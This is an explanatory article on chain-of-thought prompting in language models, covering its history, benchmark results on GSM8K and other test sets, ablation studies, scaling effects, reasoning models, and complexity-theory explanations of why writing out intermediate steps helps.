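# Chain-of-thought prompting, and when it is preferred to self-consistency, Tree of Thoughts, ReAct and SayCan

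## What is a chain-of-thought prompt?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. It works through the prompt alone, which is the text that the model receives and continues. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the first version of the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, with the working written out, and the model then wrote out its own working for a new problem. Later that year, other researchers found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce much of the same effect without any solved problems.

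Chain-of-thought prompting suits problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. The language models of the early 2020s often got these wrong if they had to answer immediately. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to write out such steps without being prompted to, so "chain of thought" now means both a response to a particular kind of prompt and something that current models do by default.

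### How a language model continues a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" is a likely token and "of" is an unlikely one. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. Questions are answered the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely continuation because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. Once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes likely.

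The model predicts each part of its answer from the user's question and everything it has written so far, and chain-of-thought prompting depends on this. Later steps can use an intermediate result as readily as the question itself, but they can just as readily use a mistake. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that models generating text this way had no means of correcting themselves and rarely recovered from an early mistake.

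Engineers call the choice of each token decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature makes the draw more or less random. The network first gives every token a raw score u. At temperature τ, the probability of token a is then

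p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1 the top token has a probability of 0.44. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10 the four tokens are nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27.

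Practitioners avoid greedy decoding for ordinary prose because it produces generic, repetitive text. That matters less for the steps of a calculation, and Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding for their chains of thought. Its drawback is that it produces only one chain per question. Sampling can produce a different chain on each run, and the chains may reach different answers.

### Solved examples in the prompt

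A demonstration is a solved example included in a prompt. Using demonstrations became popular with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model in three conditions: few-shot, with as many demonstrations as it could take in (typically 10 to 100); one-shot, with a single demonstration; and zero-shot, with only a plain-language instruction. Chain-of-thought prompts are at the low end of the few-shot range. Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations by hand for their arithmetic tests and used the same eight for every problem set except a multiple-choice one.

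Demonstrations resemble training data, but they change only the text given to the model. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that determine how it turns text into predictions. If a prompt contains three English sentences, each followed by its Spanish translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the most probable continuation is a Spanish translation of the fourth. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning and point out that it is temporary. The next conversation starts from the same weights, without anything the model learned from the demonstrations. One copy of a model can therefore switch between many tasks using a few lines of text for each, although those lines take up tokens in every prompt that uses them.

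### One problem, three prompts

In direct prompting, each demonstration is a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues inserted a chain of thought between the two and left the rest of few-shot prompting unchanged.

Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 8 more, and the user wants to know how many rolls the baker has now. The correct answer is 24 − 15 + 8 = 17. The user also has one demonstration available, in which somebody takes 4 pens from a shelf that holds 3 boxes of 5. The table shows three ways to prompt a model with the baker's problem and the continuation the user hopes for in each case.

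| Form | Answer given in the pen demonstration | Text added after the baker's question | Hoped-for continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | "The answer is 11." | None | "The answer is 17." |
| Few-shot chain of thought | "3 boxes of 5 pens is 15 pens. 15 − 4 = 11. The answer is 11." | None | "4 trays of 6 rolls is 24 rolls. 24 − 15 = 9. 9 + 8 = 17. The answer is 17." |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | No demonstration | "Let's think step by step." | "The baker starts with 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. Selling 15 leaves 9. Baking 8 more makes 17." |

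With the direct prompt, the model has to produce 17 right after "The answer is", so the network must do any arithmetic internally before writing that number. The demonstration in the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt makes a line of working the most likely continuation. The model writes 24, then 9, and both numbers are in the text when it has to produce 17.

The steps have to come before the answer, because a model can't use them to reach an answer it has already written. Wei and colleagues preferred the term "chain of thought" to "solution" or "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after the answer. The steps don't have to be arithmetic. In one of their demonstrations, about whether a pear would sink in water, the chain states that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, and concludes that the pear would float. In another, the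 chain counts the flips of a coin that starts heads up, then uses whether the count is odd or even to work out which side is showing at the end.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced the zero-shot form in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* and coined the labels "Few-shot-CoT" and "Zero-shot-CoT". The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt all end with a phrase such as "The answer is 11", which the model copies, so a short program can find the answer. Without demonstrations, the model may end its response in any way, so Kojima and colleagues ran it twice. The first run took the question and the "step by step" sentence and produced the reasoning. The second run took the question, that sentence and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. A program then took the first number in the result, so "probably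 375 and 376" counted as 375. The zero-shot form removes the need to write demonstrations for each task but requires a second run of the model.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of having a model write its working before its answer is older than prompting. Wei and colleagues credit it to *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), by Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, who built a collection of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems. They started from 34,202 questions of the kind found in graduate admission exams and paid crowdworkers to write similar ones. Each problem came with a rationale, a written derivation of the answer, and the researchers trained a network to produce the rationale first and the letter of the correct option last. Their system was more elaborate than a chain-of-thought prompt because it generated small programs, with operations such as addition and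 square roots, and running the programs produced the text. It doubled the accuracy of the baseline, while standard networks of the time did no better than guessing.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI did not use programs. They took GPT-3 models, already trained on general text, and fine-tuned them, which means they continued the training on a narrower set of examples. These came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with solutions written by people in ordinary language. The team used about 7,500 problems for training and the other 1,000 or so for testing. GSM8K later became a standard test for chain-of-thought prompting. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) reached 20.6% accuracy when fine-tuned to write out the steps, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give just the final answer. This is good early evidence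 that writing out the steps helps the model answer correctly, but these models had trained on thousands of solutions, and a handful of examples in a prompt might not have had the same effect.

Part of that gap had closed by December 2021. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, for example, the model worked digit by digit and wrote down each carry. Most of their experiments used fine-tuning, but they also put scratchpads into prompts. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of new polynomials correctly, compared with 8.8% when it had to give the result directly. Three worked examples of tracing a simple Python program line by line raised its accuracy at predicting the program's output from 11% to 26.5%. The second comparison is less reliable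 because the researchers relaxed the scoring after the model kept using the program's own name for the result instead of the one they wanted. Under the original rule, its score with the scratchpad would have been roughly zero.

People had put worked steps in prompts before January 2022, when Wei and colleagues first posted their paper, but Wei and colleagues applied the idea more broadly. They wrote the steps in everyday language instead of a notation designed for one algorithm, and used the same method for word problems, commonsense questions and symbolic puzzles, on existing models without fine-tuning. They also argued that prompting takes less work than training, because it requires only a handful of good written rationales instead of thousands. Four months later, Kojima and colleagues showed that even those few rationales are not always necessary.

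Scratchpads and chains of thought share the same underlying mechanism, since in both cases the earlier steps stay in the text and the model predicts each new token from all of it. Some researchers still treat them as different in kind. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the scratchpad as a workspace in which a model stores and reuses results, and says that a chain of thought merely lists its intermediate values in order. This seems a fair description of how people lay out the two formats.

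### From prompted steps to reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt requests one. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025.

The training usually relies on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe for reasoning, the model attempts problems with answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Each correct response earns a reward, and the training adjusts the weights to make similar responses more probable. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes an earlier step in this direction, STaR, which had a model generate chains of thought, fine-tuned it on the chains that had led to correct answers, and repeated the cycle. Lambert, in *Reinforcement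 Learning from Human Feedback*, links the large gains in performance since the end of 2024 to models that think at length in this way, because they can use extra computation while answering to produce better answers.

On the baker's problem, a GPT-3-generation model writes out the 24 and the 9 because something in the prompt has made working the likely continuation. If the user deletes the demonstration or the "step by step" sentence, the model will often jump straight to a number. A reasoning model can produce the working from the bare question, because the tendency is now in its weights. The two kinds of chain also tend to look different. A prompted chain imitates its demonstrations, which were a few sentences long in the original experiments. A reasoning model's chain takes whatever form earned rewards in training. It can be very long, with each token adding to the compute required, and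 it can return to an earlier step and revise it, which is the kind of recovery that Cobbe and colleagues found missing in 2021. Both kinds of model still produce their text one token at a time, by the same loop.

### What four other methods add

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes one line of reasoning, and the answer at the end is accepted. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) describes self-consistency as sampling several chains for one question and returning the most common answer. Tree of Thoughts adds search. The model proposes several possible next steps, rates the partial solutions and pursues the best, so it has alternatives to fall back on, which *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* says chains and scratchpads both lack. ReAct adds outside information by alternating the model's written thoughts with actions such as web searches, whose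 results go into the text before the next thought. SayCan, a planning method for robots, accounts for physical feasibility by multiplying the language model's score for each of the robot's skills by the estimated chance that the skill will succeed in the robot's present situation.

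## How much did worked demonstrations improve answers in the first experiments?

On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school mathematics problems, eight worked demonstrations roughly tripled the scores of the largest models of 2022. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, answered 17.9% of the problems correctly with direct prompting and 56.9% with a chain of thought. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, scored 96.8% with step-by-step prompting in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026). The 2022 experiments are still useful because Wei and colleagues also tried to work out which part of the demonstrations produced the improvement and how large a model had to be to benefit.

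### Arithmetic

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM in several sizes, and UL2 and Codex (an OpenAI model for writing code) in one size each. Every model answered five sets of word problems with greedy decoding, once after demonstrations that gave only the answers and once after demonstrations that also showed the steps. LaMDA's scores are averages over five random orders of the demonstrations, while the other models' scores come from a single order.

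MAWPS, one of the five sets, has subsets of different difficulty. SingleOp problems take one operation, such as adding 7 bottle caps to 7 others, and MultiArith problems take several. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with direct prompting and, after the arrow, with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | SingleOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 → 2.4 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 13.5 → 3.9 |
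| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 90.9 → 88.8 |
| Codex | 19.7 → 63.1 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 93.1 → 91.8 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 4.4 | 5.0 → 10.7 | 24.9 → 27.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 → 14.3 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 73.2 → 76.2 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 → 4.1 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 41.8 → 46.6 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 → 29.9 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 87.9 → 85.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 94.1 → 94.1 |

The gain depended heavily on how many steps a problem took. GPT-3 175B rose by 58 points on the multi-step problems in MultiArith but fell by two on the one-step problems in SingleOp. The strongest models had little room to improve on SingleOp, but this can't fully explain the difference, because LaMDA 137B got more than a quarter of those problems wrong and still gained only three points, compared with 37 on MultiArith.

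Results on the other three sets were mixed. PaLM 540B gained about ten points on SVAMP (69.4% to 79.0%) and on AQuA (25.2% to 35.8%), but less than two on ASDiv. LaMDA 137B fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on AQuA, though both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

PaLM's 56.9% on GSM8K narrowly beat the previous best of 55%. Cobbe and colleagues had reached that figure by fine-tuning GPT-3 and training a second model, the verifier, to pick the best of many candidate solutions. PaLM is about three times the size of GPT-3, so the comparison is uneven. Among models of 175 billion parameters, chain-of-thought prompting (46.9%) did better than fine-tuning alone (33%) and worse than fine-tuning with the verifier. Even this comparison is loose, since the prompted version of GPT-3 had received extra training in following instructions, but the result is strong for a prompt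 with only eight handwritten examples.

### Commonsense questions and symbolic puzzles

Gains on commonsense questions were smaller and less consistent. With a chain of thought, PaLM 540B improved from 49.0% to 65.3% at working out dates and from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. It also improved at turning requests into plans for a robot. It rose from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, a task on which an unaided sports enthusiast scored 84%. But it gained less than two points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GPT-3 175B dropped from 79.5% to 73.5% on the same test.

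The symbolic puzzles showed the largest gains. One asks for the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". PaLM 540B solved under 8% of these with direct prompting and nearly all of them with a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues called this a toy task because the demonstrations lay out the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. Their test with longer names is more informative because the model had to extend the procedure. The demonstrations showed only two-word names, yet PaLM 540B solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, where direct prompting failed.

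### Which part of the demonstration helped?

A chain of thought writes out an equation, makes the response longer, and may help the model use relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested these effects separately with three ablations, experiments that remove or alter one ingredient of a method to see whether the gain remains. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K, where direct prompting scored 6.5% and the full chain of thought 14.3%.

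When the demonstrations contained only an equation before the answer, the model scored 5.4%. The equation by itself therefore does not explain the gain on GSM8K. On SVAMP, whose problems take fewer steps, it explains most of it: the equation-only prompt scored 35.1%, against 29.5% for direct prompting and 36.7% for the full chain. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one go. Their example is a player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote "4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6", using the minutes where it needed the points. With a chain of thought it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added the two to get 9. (The example is an odd one, because the mistaken equation also comes to 9 if one calculates it correctly.)

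Another prompt replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The dots gave the model extra tokens, and so extra computation, without any content. This prompt scored 6.4%, the same as direct prompting to within the noise, so the extra tokens alone did not help this model, at least at the length of an equation. The experiment did not test whether they would help at the length of a full chain, which is usually longer, or in a model trained to use dots.

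The last ablation moved the steps to after the answer, and the model scored 6.1%. If the worked solutions helped mainly by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, it should still have improved. On the last-letter puzzle, the same change lowered LaMDA's score from 77.5% to zero. This ablation seems the most informative of the three because it changed only the position of the steps and kept all the content of the demonstrations.

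These differences are all eight or nine points, on a model that answered most of the test questions wrong. They are still well outside the noise, since shuffling the order of the demonstrations gave a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less. PaLM 540B showed a similar pattern.

### Different writers, examples and orders

Earlier researchers had found that reordering the demonstrations in a prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy on sentiment classification from near chance to 93.4%. To test whether chain-of-thought prompting was similarly fragile, Wei and colleagues had two more co-authors write their own steps for the same eight problems. LaMDA 137B scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with the three writers' versions, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. It scored between 12.6% and 12.7% with each of three sets of demonstrations drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems, with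 steps written by crowdworkers. Every version beat direct prompting by a wide margin, so the gain on arithmetic did not depend on one person's style.

The puzzle about coin flips was an exception. LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one writer's steps, 77.5% with another's and 71.4% with the third's, where guessing would score 50%. The order of the demonstrations also mattered here, and scores for the weakest version varied with a standard deviation of 11 points. Wei and colleagues suspected that several demonstrations in a row with the same answer had biased the model towards that answer. Results also depended on the writer when the task was to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

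These checks all used demonstrations that matched the type of problem being tested. Kojima and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 worked commonsense questions before MultiArith problems, and it scored 27.0%, compared with 88.2% after arithmetic demonstrations. On AQuA, which is multiple-choice like the commonsense questions, the score fell much less, from 39.0% to 31.9%.

### Reading the chains

Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA 137B's chains for GSM8K, 50 that ended in the right answer and 50 that did not. Nearly all of the chains with right answers were sound. Two were right by luck according to the paper's main text, but only one according to its appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins and answered 12 without subtracting. The answer was right because the number left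 over also happens to be 12.

Of the 50 wrong chains, 46% needed only a small repair:

- In 8%, the only fault was a miscalculation.
- In 16%, the model had put a wrong number into an otherwise correct argument, for example multiplying a coach's 15 weekly hours by her hourly pay of 30 dollars instead of by 50 weeks.
- In 22%, one step was missing. Asked how many instructions two recipes have in total, the model worked out 20 and 40 and then answered 40.

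The other 54% had serious errors, mostly in understanding the question, and some were incoherent. Adding a calculator therefore helped only a little, raising LaMDA from 14.3% to 17.8% and PaLM 540B from 56.9% to 58.6%.

The even split between right and wrong chains can mislead, because LaMDA solved only one in seven GSM8K problems, so most of its chains were wrong. Wei and colleagues add that a right answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning when there are only a few options to choose from, since a lucky guess is more likely.

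### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues asked whether the model needed worked examples at all. They tested their one-sentence instruction on 12 sets of problems, covering arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic puzzles and other logical tasks. Most of the experiments used the same 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used, again with greedy decoding. These are its scores on two of the arithmetic sets, in per cent:

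| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no demonstrations | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Direct, eight demonstrations | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Chain of thought, eight demonstrations | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The instruction alone improved accuracy about four-fifths as much as eight worked demonstrations did. Eight demonstrations without steps helped far less. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the model to write steps, and the examples added a smaller amount. PaLM 540B improved similarly with the instruction, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

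As with worked demonstrations, the easier problems showed little change, and CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. StrategyQA rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the model was failing to answer in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with "The answer is", the gain disappeared, with direct prompting scoring 54.3% and the step-by-step version 52.3%. The coin puzzle still showed a gain with that ending, from 53.8% with direct prompting to 87.8% with the step-by-step version.

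The exact wording mattered too. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" did best. "First," came close, with 77.3%, while accuracy with "Let's think" was 57.5%. Phrases unrelated to reasoning left the model near or below its direct score of 17.7%: accuracy was 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" and 17.5% with a remark about a good restaurant. To help, a phrase had to make the model likely to continue by working through the problem.

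Without examples to imitate, the model also made different kinds of mistakes. It sometimes kept reasoning after reaching the right answer and changed it to a wrong one, or only rephrased the question. On multiple-choice questions, it might give several options as its answer, such as "B, C, and D".

### Does the ability emerge at 100 billion parameters?

In the 2022 results, small models generally gained nothing or got worse. GPT-3 6.7B fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues described small models' chains as fluent but illogical. They called chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability, one that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models, and said that it brought gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Kojima and colleagues saw the same pattern with their instruction. By December, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang,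 2022) was giving "over 100 billion parameters" as an example of the scale at which reasoning may appear.

Wei and colleagues' own table fits this threshold poorly. PaLM 62B tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. Even UL2, with 20 billion parameters, often set up the right sum but miscalculated it, and adding a calculator raised its chain-of-thought score on MAWPS from 19.1% to 42.7%. The gains did grow with size. Wei and colleagues examined 45 problems that PaLM 62B had got wrong and found that PaLM 540B solved many of them. In a problem about cutting a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, for instance, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted to inches first. But they tested only three sizes of PaLM, with none between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the data could not locate a sharp threshold. They also acknowledged that larger models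 tend to receive more training, so size may not have been the cause.

Later results show that a model does not need hundreds of billions of parameters to match PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 0.6 billion parameters scores 59.6%, slightly above PaLM 540B with its eight demonstrations. A competing model with 1 billion parameters scores only 2.2%, so models of similar size can perform very differently. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) puts the jump in performance on CommonsenseQA at about 1.6 billion parameters for all but one family of models.

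*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) may explain such jumps better. It ties them to pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a certain level, whatever the model's size, and a small model can reach that level with enough training data. If this is right, there can still be a threshold in loss, which the models of 2022 happened to cross at 100 billion parameters.

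In tests by Ariel and colleagues, small models scored much higher on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt than when forced to answer directly. The tests covered 29 models, none larger than 35 billion parameters. To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the start of the final answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens. The median score was 25.9% under that restriction and 91.9% with "Let's think step by step". Ministral 3 8B, roughly the size of the GPT-3 model that lost accuracy in 2022, went from 23.9% to 93.2%. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that small models did at least as well on GSM8K with a plain question as with a step-by-step prompt, but a plain question no longer produces a direct answer. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about working, practically every response ran past a few words.

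Ariel and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, using eight series of models. On each test, step-by-step prompting lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the series. Larger models gained more in most series on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, but not consistently on GSM8K. The claim that small models cannot benefit therefore no longer holds, though size still affects how much a model gains on some tasks.

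GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may have trained on its problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a fresh set of similar problems, and found that some models, especially the Mistral and Phi families, did worse on the new ones. Yi-6B-Chat, another small model, dropped from 40.8% to 33.4%. This much inflation in small models' scores comes nowhere near explaining a rise from 2% to over 90%. Memorised answers would also have helped when Ariel and colleagues forced the models to answer at once, yet most of those answers were wrong.

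Training can now draw out the ability while changing very little of a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 parameters. Thirteen parameters can hardly contain a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

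GSM8K has little room left to show improvement, because the best models have passed 90% on it, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Qwen4-Max, the strongest model that Ariel and colleagues tested, scored 90.2% on a sample of 100 problems when forced to answer at once and 96.3% with steps. That is a gain of 6 points, compared with 39 for PaLM 540B. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that wrong or ambiguous keys accounted for more than half of models' failures on most of the tests it examined. A lead of a point or two on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that one prompting method is better than another for current models.

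## Why does writing out the steps help a model reach the answer?

There are two main explanations, which can both be true. First, a language model can do only so many operations in sequence before it has to produce a token, and writing out a step lets it continue from an intermediate result. Second, training text usually mentions closely related facts together and distantly related ones apart, so a model may have learned every link between two distant facts and still be unable to connect them without writing out the steps in between.

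### Fixed layers and a row of coin flips

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Designers fix the number of layers before training. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates these lists using what the layer below computed for the same token and the tokens before it. Only higher layers can therefore use a layer's result. When each operation in a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many operations the model can complete in one pass. A longer prompt adds tokens for the model to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

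Writing a token gets around this limit, because on the next pass even the lowest layer can read it.

Suppose a coin starts heads up and five people each either flip it or leave it alone. A model that writes down the state after each person does the following:

| Person | State the model reads back | Action in the question | State the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | heads | flips | tails |
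| Ben | tails | leaves it | tails |
| Carla | tails | flips | heads |
| Dev | heads | flips | tails |
| Ella | tails | leaves it | tails |

To write each line, the network has to find the latest state and the next person's action, then apply one rule. In principle this takes the same few layers on the fiftieth line as on the first. A model that answers directly has to work out the combined effect of all the actions in a single pass.

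The coin puzzle has a shortcut, because the final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a network can count many tokens at once. Tracking five shuffled cups is harder. If each move rearranges the cups by its own rule, the order of the moves matters, and counting them isn't enough to find the final arrangement. Theorists use this kind of problem to show the limits of what a model can compute in a single pass.

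### What the theorems prove

The proofs compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n (for example, as n²). TC0 also allows gates that take a majority vote, which makes counting possible. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n. Most complexity theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1, and several of the results below assume this.

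Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks: evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps the set of possible numbers finite. They proved that if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer either task directly at every input length. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer of constant size can solve either task at any length if it writes out the steps, and their construction needs five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. They attribute the difference to "effective depth", which grows with the length of the chain because each output is fed back as input.

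*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how many steps a model needs, again assuming precision that grows with log n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies the same question with constant precision, which is closer to real hardware.

| Steps written, for an input of length n | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
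|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with memory of about log n | Still only AC0 |
| About n | All regular languages | Anything a circuit of about n gates can compute |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Anything a circuit of polynomial size can compute, which includes P |

A regular language is a set of inputs that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each input once, in order. Tracking the coin takes two states, and tracking the five cups takes 120. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the linear result with a transformer that writes the machine's new state after each input symbol, as in the coin table. In Li and colleagues' construction, the model computes one gate of the circuit per step and writes down its value. They give the cup problem as an example of a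 task that a transformer can do with about n steps but not without any, provided TC0 and NC1 differ. Coin flips separate transformers that write steps from those that don't only at constant precision, because TC0 circuits can tell odd from even on long inputs but AC0 circuits cannot.

The limits on direct answers hold for fairly standard transformers, but Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions with intermediate steps assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how each layer normalises its input. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Polynomially many passes through a large model may also take far too much computation to be practical.

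The bigger gap is between what a network can express and what it learns. If no weights solve a problem, training cannot find any that do, so the limits on direct answers apply to every trained model. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well.

The limits also concern inputs that grow without bound. The baker's problem takes three operations, and a large model has dozens of layers, so the theorems don't rule out a model answering it without writing out the steps. The theorems alone can't explain why chains of thought helped so much on school word problems.

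### Training small models on the cup problem

Li and colleagues tested whether a chain helps in training simply because it gives the model more information about how to solve the problem. They trained small transformers in three ways. One group saw only final answers. A second learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. The third also learned to predict every intermediate result, but at the matching point in the input, where it could not feed its predictions back in. On the cup problem, only the models that wrote their steps did well. Without a chain, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing one position out of five. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, shallow models in the third group coped with moderately long inputs. We would expect this pattern if feeding results back in matters for serial problems.

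He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many successive rearrangements, or moves, a model can track before its direct answers fail. They used 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, so a guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote the running result after each move solved every length up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler before the model answered, accuracy dropped to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%. Adding layers to models without a chain raised the limit but did not remove it. They could track about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even though their training also supplied the running result at every position.

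Another of their experiments is relevant to the baker's problem. It used a different system of 60 moves, which does have a fixed-depth shortcut. Models without a chain still got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 moves, because they had not learned the shortcut in training. A chain can therefore help even where a single pass would be enough in principle, since applying one move and writing down the result may be much easier to learn than a method that handles the whole input at once.

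The evidence from full-size models is harder to interpret. In a study by He and colleagues, four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finished their chains on the competition problems in MATH-500. Replacing each chain with filler before forcing an answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, while shuffling the chain's sentences lowered it by at most 4.5 points. But a finished chain usually states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer along with the work. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chains on problems from AIME, an American school competition, it got 33% right, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. The experiment confirms that these models do their work in the chain. It can't show that each problem needed serial work, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on MATH-500 with the best possible weights.

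### Bridging facts that rarely appear together

Writing out the steps can help even when a question needs very few. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France is unlikely to mention the climate of Paris. A model trained on such pages has often seen France linked to Paris and Paris linked to its climate, but has rarely seen France linked directly to the climate of Paris. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can then use the familiar link between Paris and its climate.

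In terms of probability, let A be the country, B its capital and C the climate. If A tells us nothing more about C once we know B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model can estimate both factors on the right from pages it has read, even if it has never seen A and C together.

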